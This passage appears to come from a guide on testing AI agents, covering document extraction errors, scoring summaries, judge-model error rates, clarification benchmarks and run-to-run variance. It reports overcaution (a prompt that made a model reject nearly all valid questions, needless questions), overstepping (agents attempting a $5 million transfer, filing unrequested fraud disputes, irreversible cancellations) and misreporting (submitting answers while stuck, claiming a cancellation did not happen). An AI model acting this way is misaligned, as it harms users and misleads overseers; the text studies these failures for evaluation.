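OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 50% and makes 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4. These figures don't fit the table. If GPT-5.4's accuracy is 36.1%, a 46% cut in errors would put GPT-5.5 at about 65%, so the comparison probably used a different set-up.

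Text extraction can damage a table without making it look damaged. In one of Databricks' examples, the text extracted from a table in the February 1950 bulletin has wrong figures for July 1941 and May 1942. Extraction can also shift a row or lose a footnote or a subheading. Losing a line matters most if it contains the unit. The March 1941 bulletin gives customs duties in thousands of dollars, while a table from March 1980 gives government debt in millions, so an agent that confuses the units could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The extracted text also leaves out charts altogether. A tester can check this stage without running the agent, by comparing a sample of extracted tables with the original pages.

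Outdated figures are harder to notice because the agent reads them correctly. The September 2013 bulletin gives the country's liabilities to foreigners for several months of that year, and the December issue revises the figures for March, May and June. Agents often stopped at the first plausible figure, even when instructed to find the latest one. *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses the same documents with a prompt instructing the agent to prefer the latest revision and not to rely on the first match. Databricks' results suggest that this instruction isn't enough. When Databricks tried to make agents check for revisions, the agents often searched repeatedly until they filled the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, and lost track of results they had already confirmed. A tester can check whether an agent returns outdated figures by storing two versions of a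 document that differ in one figure and asking for the current value.

The test also has to be strict about numbers, with a tolerance that covers only legitimate rounding. Without any documents, the models gave the exact answer to fewer than 3% of the questions, but came within 5% of the right number on 17–24%. On a question about federal debt, they used another agency's figures and the wrong definition of debt but were off by only about 0.5%, so a test that allowed a 1% error would have passed that answer.

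### Overlooked files and wrong conclusions

Most companies keep their information in a mixture of files, and people requesting work seldom specify which ones matter. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on month-end bookkeeping for ten fictional companies. The tasks for each company draw on about 73 files, and each task requires seven or eight of them on average. Accountants wrote the 160 tasks and an average of 14 yes-or-no criteria for each, such as whether the answer gives the right total.

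Claude Fable 5 did best of the nine models, meeting 56.4% of the criteria, but only 9.5% of its runs met all of them. As with tickets, a mostly correct answer can still leave someone with incorrect accounts.

In a practice task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a law firm recorded the costs it paid for clients. The firm had wrongly booked $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as its own expenses. The agent found the bills but never opened the addendum that determined how to treat them. It saw a balance of zero in both sets of records, took this as evidence that the records were right, and reported that the accounts needed no adjustment. The answer included several correct totals and one small correction, and met 11 of the 24 criteria. A tester who checked only those totals would have missed the most important error.

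Benchek and colleagues had a judge model sort 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models. Reasoning errors made up 59–79% of each model's failures, while incomplete searches and ignored instructions together made up 17–36%. In some of the reasoning errors, the agent found a relevant document but misread it. Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as written permission from a donor, and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In another task, both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the floor area in a new lease for the whole company's total.

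A tester can tell these causes apart by rerunning a failed task with only the necessary files, as Databricks did with pages. If the agent succeeds, it probably failed earlier because it didn't find the information or lost it among other material. If it still fails, the tester should look at how the agent interprets the text.

### Mistakes in the summary itself

An agent can read the right text and still misstate it. Take an invented contract clause:

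> Either party may end this agreement on 60 days' written notice. If the Customer ends it before 1 March 2028, the Customer must pay a fee of two months' charges, unless the Supplier has missed the agreed service level in three consecutive months. The Supplier must return the Customer's data within 30 days of the end date and delete its own copies within 90 days.

A summary of this clause could go wrong in several ways:

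| Mistake | In the summary |
|---|---|
| Invented content | "The supplier must help the customer move to a new provider." |
| Altered number | "Either party must give 30 days' notice." |
| Dropped qualification | "A customer that ends the agreement must pay two months' charges." |
| Wrong attribution | "The customer must delete its copies of the data within 90 days." |
| Omission | Nothing about deleting the data |

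A reader who has only the summary can't reliably spot any of these errors. The dropped qualification is easy to miss even when the reader can see the original clause, because every word in the summary sentence has a basis in it. But the sentence omits the date and the exception, so a narrow rule sounds general. The same thing happens when a summary of a medical study presents a result for one group of patients as if it applied to everyone.

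A tester can find false statements by checking each sentence of the summary against the document, but this won't reveal omissions. To find those, the tester has to start from the document and decide which of its facts the summary needed.

### Two scores for one summary

Acceptable summaries of this clause can differ in wording, but their statements all agree with the clause and they include its important points. Each of these conditions gives a score:

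```
supported claims = claims that agree with the source / claims in the summary
covered facts    = listed facts the summary states correctly / facts on the list
```

For the second score, the tester lists the necessary facts before seeing the summary. The clause contains six. Suppose the agent writes a summary with five claims:

| Fact on the tester's list | Claim in the summary | Claim supported? | Fact covered? |
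|---|---|---|---|
| Either party can end the agreement | Either the customer or the supplier can end the agreement | Yes | Yes |
| They must give 60 days' written notice | They must give 60 days' written notice | Yes | Yes |
| A customer that ends it before 1 March 2028 pays two months' charges | A customer that leaves before 1 March 2028 pays two months' charges | Yes | Yes |
| There is no fee if the supplier has missed the service level in three consecutive months | There is no fee if the supplier has missed the service level in any three months | **No** | **No** |
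| The supplier must return the data within 30 days of the end date | The supplier must return the data within 30 days of the end date | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier must delete its copies within 90 days | None | – | **No** |

Four of the five claims are supported (80%), and the summary covers four of the six facts (67%). The altered condition lowers both scores, while the omission lowers only the coverage score.

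A bad summary can have a perfect score on one of the two measures:

| Summary | Supported claims | Covered facts |
|---|---|---|
| The five claims above | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| "Either party can end the agreement." | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| All six facts, plus "The customer may withhold its last payment until the data arrives" | 6 of 7 (86%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The second summary is true but nearly useless. The third is complete but could lead a customer to break the contract, so a test should report both scores and require a minimum for each. For a contract, it makes sense to fail any summary with an unsupported claim.

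*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of scores for answers to questions about images. People list the essential facts for each image, and a judge model checks whether an answer covers enough of them and whether it contradicts anything. One answer about a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it put the artist's signature in the wrong place and in the wrong colour. The two scores ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 differently. Gemini passed on coverage in 67.7% of its answers, against 59.9% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers, against 58.8% for Gemini. Their overall results were close, with 46.9% of Gemini's answers and 44.1% of GPT-5's passing both checks.

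The scores also depend on some of the tester's choices. If the tester counts the first two claims of the five-claim summary as one, its share of supported claims falls from 80% to 75%, although the text is the same. Claims can also depend on each other. The third claim is true only with an exception, so the checker needs to see the whole summary, not just one sentence at a time. The list of facts can also be incomplete. If the tester had forgotten the deletion of data, the summary would have covered four of five facts, and nobody would have noticed the omission. A second person should therefore draw up a list independently, at least for some of the documents.

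### Asking questions and changing the source

Another way to test the summary is to ask questions that a reader can answer correctly only if the summary is right. Suppose the supplier missed the service level in January, March and June 2027, and the customer ended the agreement that July. Does the customer owe a fee? Under the clause it does, because the three months weren't consecutive. Someone with only the five-claim summary would answer no. They also couldn't say when the supplier must delete its copies, which reveals the omission.

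A person or a second model can answer the questions from the summary alone, and the tester compares those answers with the ones from the clause. Short answers like "yes" and "90 days" are much easier to compare than two pieces of prose. But the test covers only the questions asked, so it would miss an invented sentence about the last payment unless one of them was about payments.

The questions also need to be impossible to answer from general knowledge. While building its benchmark, Databricks found that models had memorised a surprising number of historical financial statistics, and it removed the questions they could answer without the documents. A tester can screen questions the same way by first asking each one without the summary.

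Small edits to the source reveal whether the agent is really using it. The tester changes one detail in the document, runs the agent again and checks whether the summary changes accordingly:

| Edit to the clause | What should change in the summary |
|---|---|
| "60 days" becomes "45 days" | The notice period |
| "Unless" becomes "even if" | The exception disappears, and the fee applies anyway |
| "Three consecutive months" becomes "any three months" | The condition for avoiding the fee |
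| A different typeface | Nothing of substance |

If the summary still gives 60 days after the first edit, the agent may have relied on a typical notice period or read an old copy of the file. The third edit would expose the mistake in the five-claim summary, since the agent would write "any three months" for both versions. This method doesn't require anyone to write a perfect summary, but it can't show that a summary is right, because an agent could reflect every edit correctly and still add the same invented sentence each time. Wording varies between runs, so the tester should compare the affected fact rather than the whole text.

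### What the leaderboards measure

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 1,719 requests about documents from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The model must summarize a document, find facts in it or make comparisons, using only that document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the longest has 32,000, so most are much shorter than the files a company's agent might have to search.

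Three judge models assess each response, which passes only if every claim that needs support has it. The judges also reject responses that don't properly answer the request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the response says the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document fully supports this response, but the response gives no reasons. The second check removes empty answers, but it is less exact than a list of required facts and could let through a response that leaves out one important condition.

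In a later version with better judges, Cheng and colleagues reported a top score of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). So in late 2025 the best model still failed on about one request in four. Newer models weren't always better at sticking to the document. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, nearly 20 points below GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it led the overall ranking, which also includes general knowledge, web search and images.

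Vectara, a company that sells software for searching and summarising business documents, runs a leaderboard that tests only summaries. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and technology, and tells it to summarise each one using only the text provided, in no more than a fifth of the original length. A checker named HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, meaning that it contains content the source doesn't support. When Vectara introduced this larger set of articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. Rates were higher for technical texts and generally rose with the length of the article.

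A model can do well on this leaderboard by writing very little, because the hallucination rate doesn't count omissions. It doesn't count refusals either, so Vectara separately reports how often each model produced a summary. Vectara also reports the average summary length, which helps when comparing models because a longer summary has more chances to contain an error but may still be more useful.

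The rates from the two leaderboards aren't comparable because the tasks and checkers differ. Both sets of results are also about a year old. The leaderboards are now mainly useful as test designs that a tester can copy, using the kind of documents the agent will have to read.

### How often automatic checkers agree with people

Both leaderboards depend on a model to recognise unsupported claims, so their scores are only as good as that model. Jacovi and colleagues compared their three judges with human labels on 402 responses. Cheng and colleagues did the same for their image questions, and Benchek and colleagues for 1,687 accounting criteria, each of which three experts had labelled. This table converts their results into false passes and false fails:

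| Checker | What it decides | Bad answers it passed | Good answers it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Does the document support the whole response? | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | The same | 32% | 17% |
| Cheng and colleagues' judge | Is the answer about the image free of contradictions? | 22% | 18% |
| Cheng and colleagues' judge | Does the answer cover the essential facts? | 17% | 36% |
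| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Does the answer meet this one accounting criterion? | 3% | 3% |

The accounting judge agreed with the experts' majority on 97.1% of the criteria. It is a much newer model than the first three, but its work is also easier because it checks one small point at a time, such as whether the answer gives a total of $23,500, and doesn't have to search a long document for support. The data can't show which difference explains the high agreement. With 14 criteria per task and independent errors, about one task in three would still have at least one wrong verdict.

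A checker can have high overall accuracy while missing almost every bad response. About 87% of the responses in Jacovi and colleagues' sample were well supported, so a judge that passed everything would have been right about 87% of the time. With one prompt, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 84.7% while passing 94% of the bad responses. With another, its accuracy fell to 80.5%, but it passed only 32% of them. Jacovi and colleagues chose the second prompt because they used a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad responses. Anyone who evaluates a checker should ask separately how often it passes bad responses and how often it rejects good ones.

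These errors also make different agents look more alike. Suppose one agent's responses are fully supported 95% of the time and another's 60% of the time. A judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rates would pass 86% of the first agent's responses and 71% of the second's, so a true difference of 35 points would shrink to 15. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both agents. But models tend to favour their own output, so Jacovi and colleagues average the verdicts of judges from three companies. Averaging reduces that bias but doesn't help with mistakes that all three judges miss.

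According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), even checkers trained specially for this task, such as HHEM, struggle on FaithBench, a set of summaries from ten models in which people have marked the unsupported content. FaithBench concentrates on summaries that checkers disagree about, so checkers should do better on ordinary ones. But Vectara's announcement gives no error rates for the version of HHEM used for its new leaderboard, so small differences between models on the leaderboard may not mean much.

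Annotators don't always agree on what counts as an error. If a summary of the contract clause adds that 1 March 2028 is a Wednesday, the statement is true, but the clause doesn't contain it. Some annotators would mark it as unsupported, and others would accept it as harmless. The tester should write down how to label such cases before anyone starts. Otherwise, some of the checker's disagreements with the annotators will arise because the annotators applied different rules.

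A judge model can assess a summary better if it first sees labelled summaries of the same document. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, in which the judge reads several of other models' summaries of an article, with errors marked by people, and then assesses a new summary of that article. Its verdicts agreed with people's notably more often than those of existing automatic methods. The method suits a fixed set of test documents, because the tester can label a few summaries of each one and reuse them for every new version of the agent. It doesn't work for a contract that a customer has just uploaded, because nobody has labelled any summaries of it.

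## Answers to the wrong question

An agent can carry out every step competently and still pursue the wrong goal. The agent in the Lisbon example accurately listed the flights for 15 May but never changed the booking. When testers compare a summary with a contract, or run the earlier tests of bookings, tickets and queries, they already know what the user wanted.

### Five mistakes about the goal

| Mistake | Request | What the agent does |
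|---|---|---|
| Misread intent | "I'd like to swap this kettle for the white one" | Processes a return and refunds the price |
| Guessed detail | "Set an alarm to wake me up" | Sets it for 7:00 |
| Silent choice between readings | "Show me the person with id 5" | Looks up actor number 5, although "person" could mean someone else |
| False premise accepted | "Refund the fee I paid for my bag" | Refunds 30 euros, although the bag was free |
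| Wrong scope | "Cancel my flight home" | Cancels the outbound flight too (too wide), or cancels the flight for only one of two passengers (too narrow) |

The alarm request comes from *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), and the request about a person comes from *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026). The other requests are invented.

The kettle and flight-home requests are clear, but the agent gets them wrong, so comparing the resulting records with the expected ones will catch both mistakes. In the other three rows, the request has a gap or an error, so the right output may be a question or a correction. A test that checks only for changed records can't detect either.

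A user can also change the goal during a run. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use websites for someone wearing smart glasses. In one task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash saved a video about ironing T-shirts, and the user then asked for a tutorial on operating the iron instead. The agent saved a suitable tutorial but left the first video in the list. On 98 tasks with a changed request, it succeeded 73.5% of the time if the change arrived while it was working, and 53.1% if it had already finished. It had fewer steps left in the second case, but most of the additional failures were runs like this one, in which it added the right answer without removing the outdated one.

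### Why ordinary tests miss them

Scoring an agent against an expected result only works if the request has one correct reading. Benchmark designers therefore often reword a task until only one outcome is possible, as Yao and colleagues did for τ-bench, and auditors of SQL benchmarks count an ambiguous question as an annotation error. This makes scoring more reliable, but it also excludes the ambiguous requests that an agent could misread. A high score on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent handles the vague requests that real users send.

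If some ambiguity remains, the test may reward a guess. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HIL-BENCH* that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that asks about it. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens. In 28 of their tasks, the wearer's request could refer to more than one visible object, and the agent could ask which. Four models together succeeded in 78 of 112 runs, judged by the final state of the website. The researchers read those 78 runs and found that the agent had received an answer to a question in three. In 69, at least two objects were still plausible when the agent chose. Across all six main models, agents asked a question in only three of 168 runs.

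An agent can also fail a test for pausing when it should. In an example from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a cost-cautious user wanted a fixed price before the agent sent someone an offer of work. The agent stopped to check and got no credit on the original test because the offer was unfinished. The simulated user, who still wanted to hire the person, rated the run 2 out of 5.

An agent can act on a vague request without asking for clarification if one output would be acceptable under every plausible reading. For example, "the cheapest flight to London" may or may not include flights to Gatwick, but this makes no difference if the cheapest flight of all lands at Heathrow. Chen and colleagues use the same condition to find tasks that an agent could solve without the missing information. If no output satisfies every reading, and nothing in the records rules a reading out, the agent has to ask.

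### A pair of booking requests

Pairs of requests that differ in one detail can show whether an agent refuses everything and whether it asks for clarification when it should. In the Lisbon booking example, if the flights on 13 May also have free seats, the agent can act on "Move my flight to the next day" without asking, but it should ask about "Move my flight by a day", which could mean a day earlier or later.

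The vague request needs two runs, one in which the customer answers "earlier" and one in which they answer "later". Otherwise an agent that always picks the later date could pass by luck. A fourth case uses the same vague request but adds a note to the booking, dated that morning, in which the traveller asks to fly on 13 May. The agent can now find the answer itself, so asking would waste the customer's time.

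| Case | Request | What the records add | Expected date | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "To the next day" | Nothing | 15 May | No |
| 2 | "By a day" (the customer means earlier) | Nothing | 13 May | Yes |
| 3 | "By a day" (the customer means later) | Nothing | 15 May | Yes |
| 4 | "By a day" | A note asking for 13 May | 13 May | No |

The test then has to check the questions as well as the records:

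```
passed = (final_records == expected_records
          and asked_for_date_before_first_write == question_needed
          and irrelevant_questions == 0)
```

Three simple agents show why both checks matter:

| Agent | Passes on records alone | Passes with the check on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the later date | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Always asks for the date | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Reads the records and asks only if they leave the date open | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

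The agent that always asks looks perfect if we judge it only by the records, because the simulated customer answers every time. A real customer who had just written "to the next day" would be annoyed by the question.

If the airline's rules require the agent to confirm every change before making it, the test shouldn't count the confirmation message as unnecessary. The message also protects against a wrong guess, as long as it states the new date and the customer reads it.

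*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the records or the tools. The agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts scores 0%, as does one that always refuses. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

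For tasks that change records, a program checks whether the agent made the critical change, and a judge model checks whether the reply refuses the request or asks the user a question. An agent fails if it cancels a flight and then claims it didn't. It also fails if it stops without explaining why, because the user can't tell what went wrong.

The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 59.5% and 59.4%, but they got there differently:

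| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash would have ranked first of these three on a test made up only of feasible tasks. Agents were best at noticing that a tool they needed was missing (67% of pairs right on average) and worst at noticing that two sources contradicted each other (28%). In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. When the problem emerged only during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had revealed it.

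A language model generated the tasks, but three people each rated at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs as well designed. Each model attempted each task once, and several companies have released stronger models since.

### Questions as the expected output

NoisyToolBench, the benchmark in Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper, was an early test in which the agent had to ask about faulty requests. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 requests for 100 real tools. Among the faulty ones, 56.0% lacked key information, 17.3% contained an error, 15.3% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11.3% were ambiguous. The researchers then rewrote 200 clear requests to include these faults, and added the question the agent should ask and its answer. A program gives the agent the answer only if its question is close enough in meaning to the expected one.

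With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o asked the expected question in 52% of tasks with missing information and 18% of tasks that could be read in several ways. Instructing it to check the request before each tool call raised these figures to 90% and 80%. The share of tasks with the right calls rose less, from 48% to 58% and from 28% to 46%, so asking the right question didn't guarantee that the model would use the answer properly. Wang and colleagues also counted redundant questions. GPT-4o asked fewer than one per task with the new prompt, but Gemini 1.5, combined with a method that explores many possible actions, asked more than five when information was missing. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

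HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues, makes the gaps harder to notice. People inserted 1,131 gaps into its 150 SQL tasks and 150 programming tasks, an average of 3.8 per task. Missing details make up 42% of the gaps, ambiguities 36% and contradictions 22%. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, which gives the missing information only if the question targets one of the gaps.

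Many gaps become apparent only when the agent explores the database or the code. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks with its normal tools, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Testers should therefore put some gaps in the records, not only in the request.

The score for questions combines two rates:

```
precision = relevant questions / all questions
recall    = gaps resolved / all gaps
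Ask-F1    = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions, and the four relevant ones resolve four of five gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. A simple average of the two rates would be 44%, which would make asking about everything look far more acceptable.

These are the results in per cent. A task counts as passed if the agent solved it in at least one of three attempts:

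| Task | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
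| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |

Fewer tasks are passed partly because the test is designed so that an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent that independently resolved each of four gaps 61% of the time would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to Claude's 39.3% on SQL. Trinh and colleagues also rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing, although guesses often succeed in practice. The recall figures are therefore a better guide than the pass rates to how often these models notice a gap.

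Trinh and colleagues then had a judge model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on false assumptions. On the SQL tasks, 73–93% of their tool-use failures were calls to the right tool with wrong arguments. Letting them ask a question barely changed this, because they seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 detected this more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of the failures that the judge classed as "alignment", Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Developers would need to fix these two problems differently, even though both lead to wrong results.

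Newer tests also find that agents often fail to ask necessary questions and ask unnecessary ones. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives mobile phone agents incomplete requests. For some requests, the missing details are in the user's history; for others, only the user knows them. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply, and 23–40% of questions were unnecessary, depending on the agent. Making an agent ask questions doesn't solve this. *PersonaCUABench* required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task. On the largest group of tasks, its average number of steps rose from 37 to 50, while its completion score changed from 0.58 to 0.55, a difference that chance could explain.

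### Refusals and corrections as the expected output

An agent should refuse a request that rests on a false premise, or correct the premise. In PremiseSQL, Lin and colleagues pair 1,800 flawed questions about databases with the originals. A flawed question may be ambiguous, contradict itself, lack a condition, or ask for something the database can't provide. The agent is expected to write a query for each original question, but only explain the flaw in each flawed one.

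Lin and colleagues tested 16 models with three prompts: an ordinary one, one with a warning that the question may contain errors, and one that asserted that the question is flawed. The averages were:

| Prompt | Flaws noticed | Original questions that got a query | Original questions accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 31.9% | 98.8% | Not measured |
| "May contain errors" | 67.2% | 90.3% | 82.6% |
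| Asserts a flaw | 93.1% | 52.3% | 32.1% |

A test with only flawed questions would have favoured the last prompt. In an extreme case, Qwen3.5-397B detected 96.8% of the flaws with that prompt but wrote a query for only 0.4% of the original questions.

Even the mild warning would cause many false alarms in normal use, where flawed questions are less common than in the test. If 50 of 1,000 questions were flawed, a model with the average rates would notice about 34 of them and wrongly call about 165 of the others invalid. Some of those rejections may be justified, since many of the original questions come from BIRD, which contains faulty questions. A tester can estimate the false alarms for a particular agent by weighting the two rates by the shares of flawed and valid requests its users send.

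With the mild warning, models noticed 97% of the self-contradictory questions but only 24% of the ambiguous ones. An agent that handles impossible requests well may therefore still choose one reading of an ambiguous request without telling the user. Lin and colleagues also analysed 8,000 failures. In 72.6% of them, the model had added an assumption that neither the question nor the database supported, as in the query that treated "person" as "actor".

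Newer models notice more of the flaws without a warning. The share rose from 26.1% for GPT-5.4 to 41.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 49.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best result but still missed more than half.

Good ambiguous test questions are hard to produce, because a question rewritten to be ambiguous often still has an obvious reading, and then the agent is right to answer it. Lin and colleagues had a model generate 4,280 candidates, and automatic checks and human reviewers rejected all but 200.

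### Requirements that the user doesn't know about

Asking the user a question helps only if the user knows the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment, but the shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. The owner hasn't looked at the logs, so he or she couldn't have warned the agent, but the agent could have read them.

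Incomplete instructions seem to be common. In 100 real programming sessions, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project itself, but would have needed the user to supply the rest.

TiGanEval, an October 2026 benchmark, has 64 programming and research tasks with five requirements each. The agent gets either the full list of requirements or a partial instruction that covers at most two. Evidence for the remaining requirements is in the project's code, records or test runs. If the agent submits work that breaks a requirement, a simulated user reports the consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again up to three times.

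Eight leading models met all the requirements in 61–83% of tasks when they had the full list, but in only 3–28% with the partial instruction. Each model's success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. After four submissions, their success rates were 23–63%. Lack of technical skill explains little of the drop, since the same models completed most tasks when they had the full list.

The researchers then audited 100 failed runs by these and four weaker models. In 72 of them, the agent had mishandled evidence about what was wanted:

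| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Followed a rule of its own instead of the one in the project's documents | 25 |
| Ran a check that printed the violation, but never fixed it | 21 |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| Never ran the check that would have revealed the requirement | 5 |

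In another 24 runs the agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call, and in four it damaged something that had worked.

One objection to this kind of test is that an agent that acts on unstated requirements may do things nobody wants, like the agents in Sierra's banking tasks that filed unrequested fraud disputes. TiGanEval limits this risk by fixing the requirements before any run, and human reviewers checked that the project's evidence supports each one and allows only one behaviour. A tester who skips this step will penalise agents for not sharing the tester's preferences.

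### When silence is reasonable

An agent has good reason to act on the most likely reading of a request instead of asking the user to confirm it. Most requests leave some details open, and asking about all of them takes longer than doing the work by hand. The most likely reading is also usually right. In EgoUseBench, the agents' unconfirmed choices were correct in at least 69 of 112 runs (62%), on tasks designed to be ambiguous. The argument for asking is that when a guess is wrong, the agent confidently delivers a wrong result, and the user may not notice until they try to use it.

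Which argument wins depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that an answer would settle the matter. Let p be the chance that the likeliest reading is wrong, L the loss from acting on it in that case, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Then the agent should ask if

```
p × L > c
```

In the Lisbon example, a Standard fare allows only one date change, so a wrong guess uses it up. If a new ticket costs 200 euros and the traveller would pay 2 euros to avoid being interrupted, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. If a hotel can correct a room request for free, and a mistake causes only 4 euros' worth of trouble, the agent should ask only when that chance is above 50%. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that applies a more general version of this rule. It asks only if the value of asking,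 minus the burden of asking, is higher than the value of acting at once.

An agent often has other options too. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, distinguish four: asking the user, searching for information, making a change that the agent can undo, and making one that it can't. They rate each option by the formula

```
utility = chance of success − λ × interaction cost − η × chance of a critical error
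```

A critical error here is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. To learn what each option leads to, the researchers copied the state of a run at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted option from each one. A controller trained on the results improved the agents' scores modestly.

A tester can use the same formula to compare agents, although the ranking may depend on the weights. Suppose one agent asks no questions, completes 90 of 100 tasks and makes four critical errors, while another asks 40 questions, completes 97 tasks and makes no critical errors. With λ = 0.1 per question, the second agent scores 0.97 − 0.04 = 0.93 and ranks higher whatever the value of η. With λ = 0.5, it scores 0.77, and the first agent ranks higher unless η is above 3.25. The tester should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results, and report the numbers of questions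 and critical errors separately.

Current agents don't seem to give much weight to whether an action can be undone. In AgentAbstain, they correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would change records and 61.8% of those that only involved getting information. In one task where they should have held back, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

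A reversible change is safe only if someone notices the mistake in time to undo it. An agent that acts on a guess should therefore state the guess, for example by writing "I've moved you to 15 May; tell me if you meant the 13th". A tester can check this by running the vague Lisbon request on two fares. On a flexible fare with free changes, the agent can pass either by asking a question or by making the change and pointing out the new date. On the Standard fare, it should pass only if it asks before making the change.

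## How many cases and repeated runs a test needs

An agent that asks about the date in one run of the vague Lisbon request may pick one without asking in the next, so a single run is weak evidence of how the agent handles that case. Repeating the case shows how consistently the agent handles it, but testers need new cases to learn how it handles other requests.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

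A language model writes one token at a time and normally draws each token at random from several likely ones. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely token. In practice, runs still differ because the computers that run the model round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model chooses. The agent then continues from the changed text, and may call a different tool and get a different result. Tool delays and the simulated customer's answers add further variation.

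In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in 12 set-ups on 500 programming tasks. They ran each set-up ten times, which gave 60,000 runs. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text. A set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so when each version is run only once, an improvement of two or three points may be due to chance.

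Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. It also lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, while another model's score barely changed. Testers should use the same temperature the agent will have in real use and repeat the runs.

### Working out pass@k and pass^k

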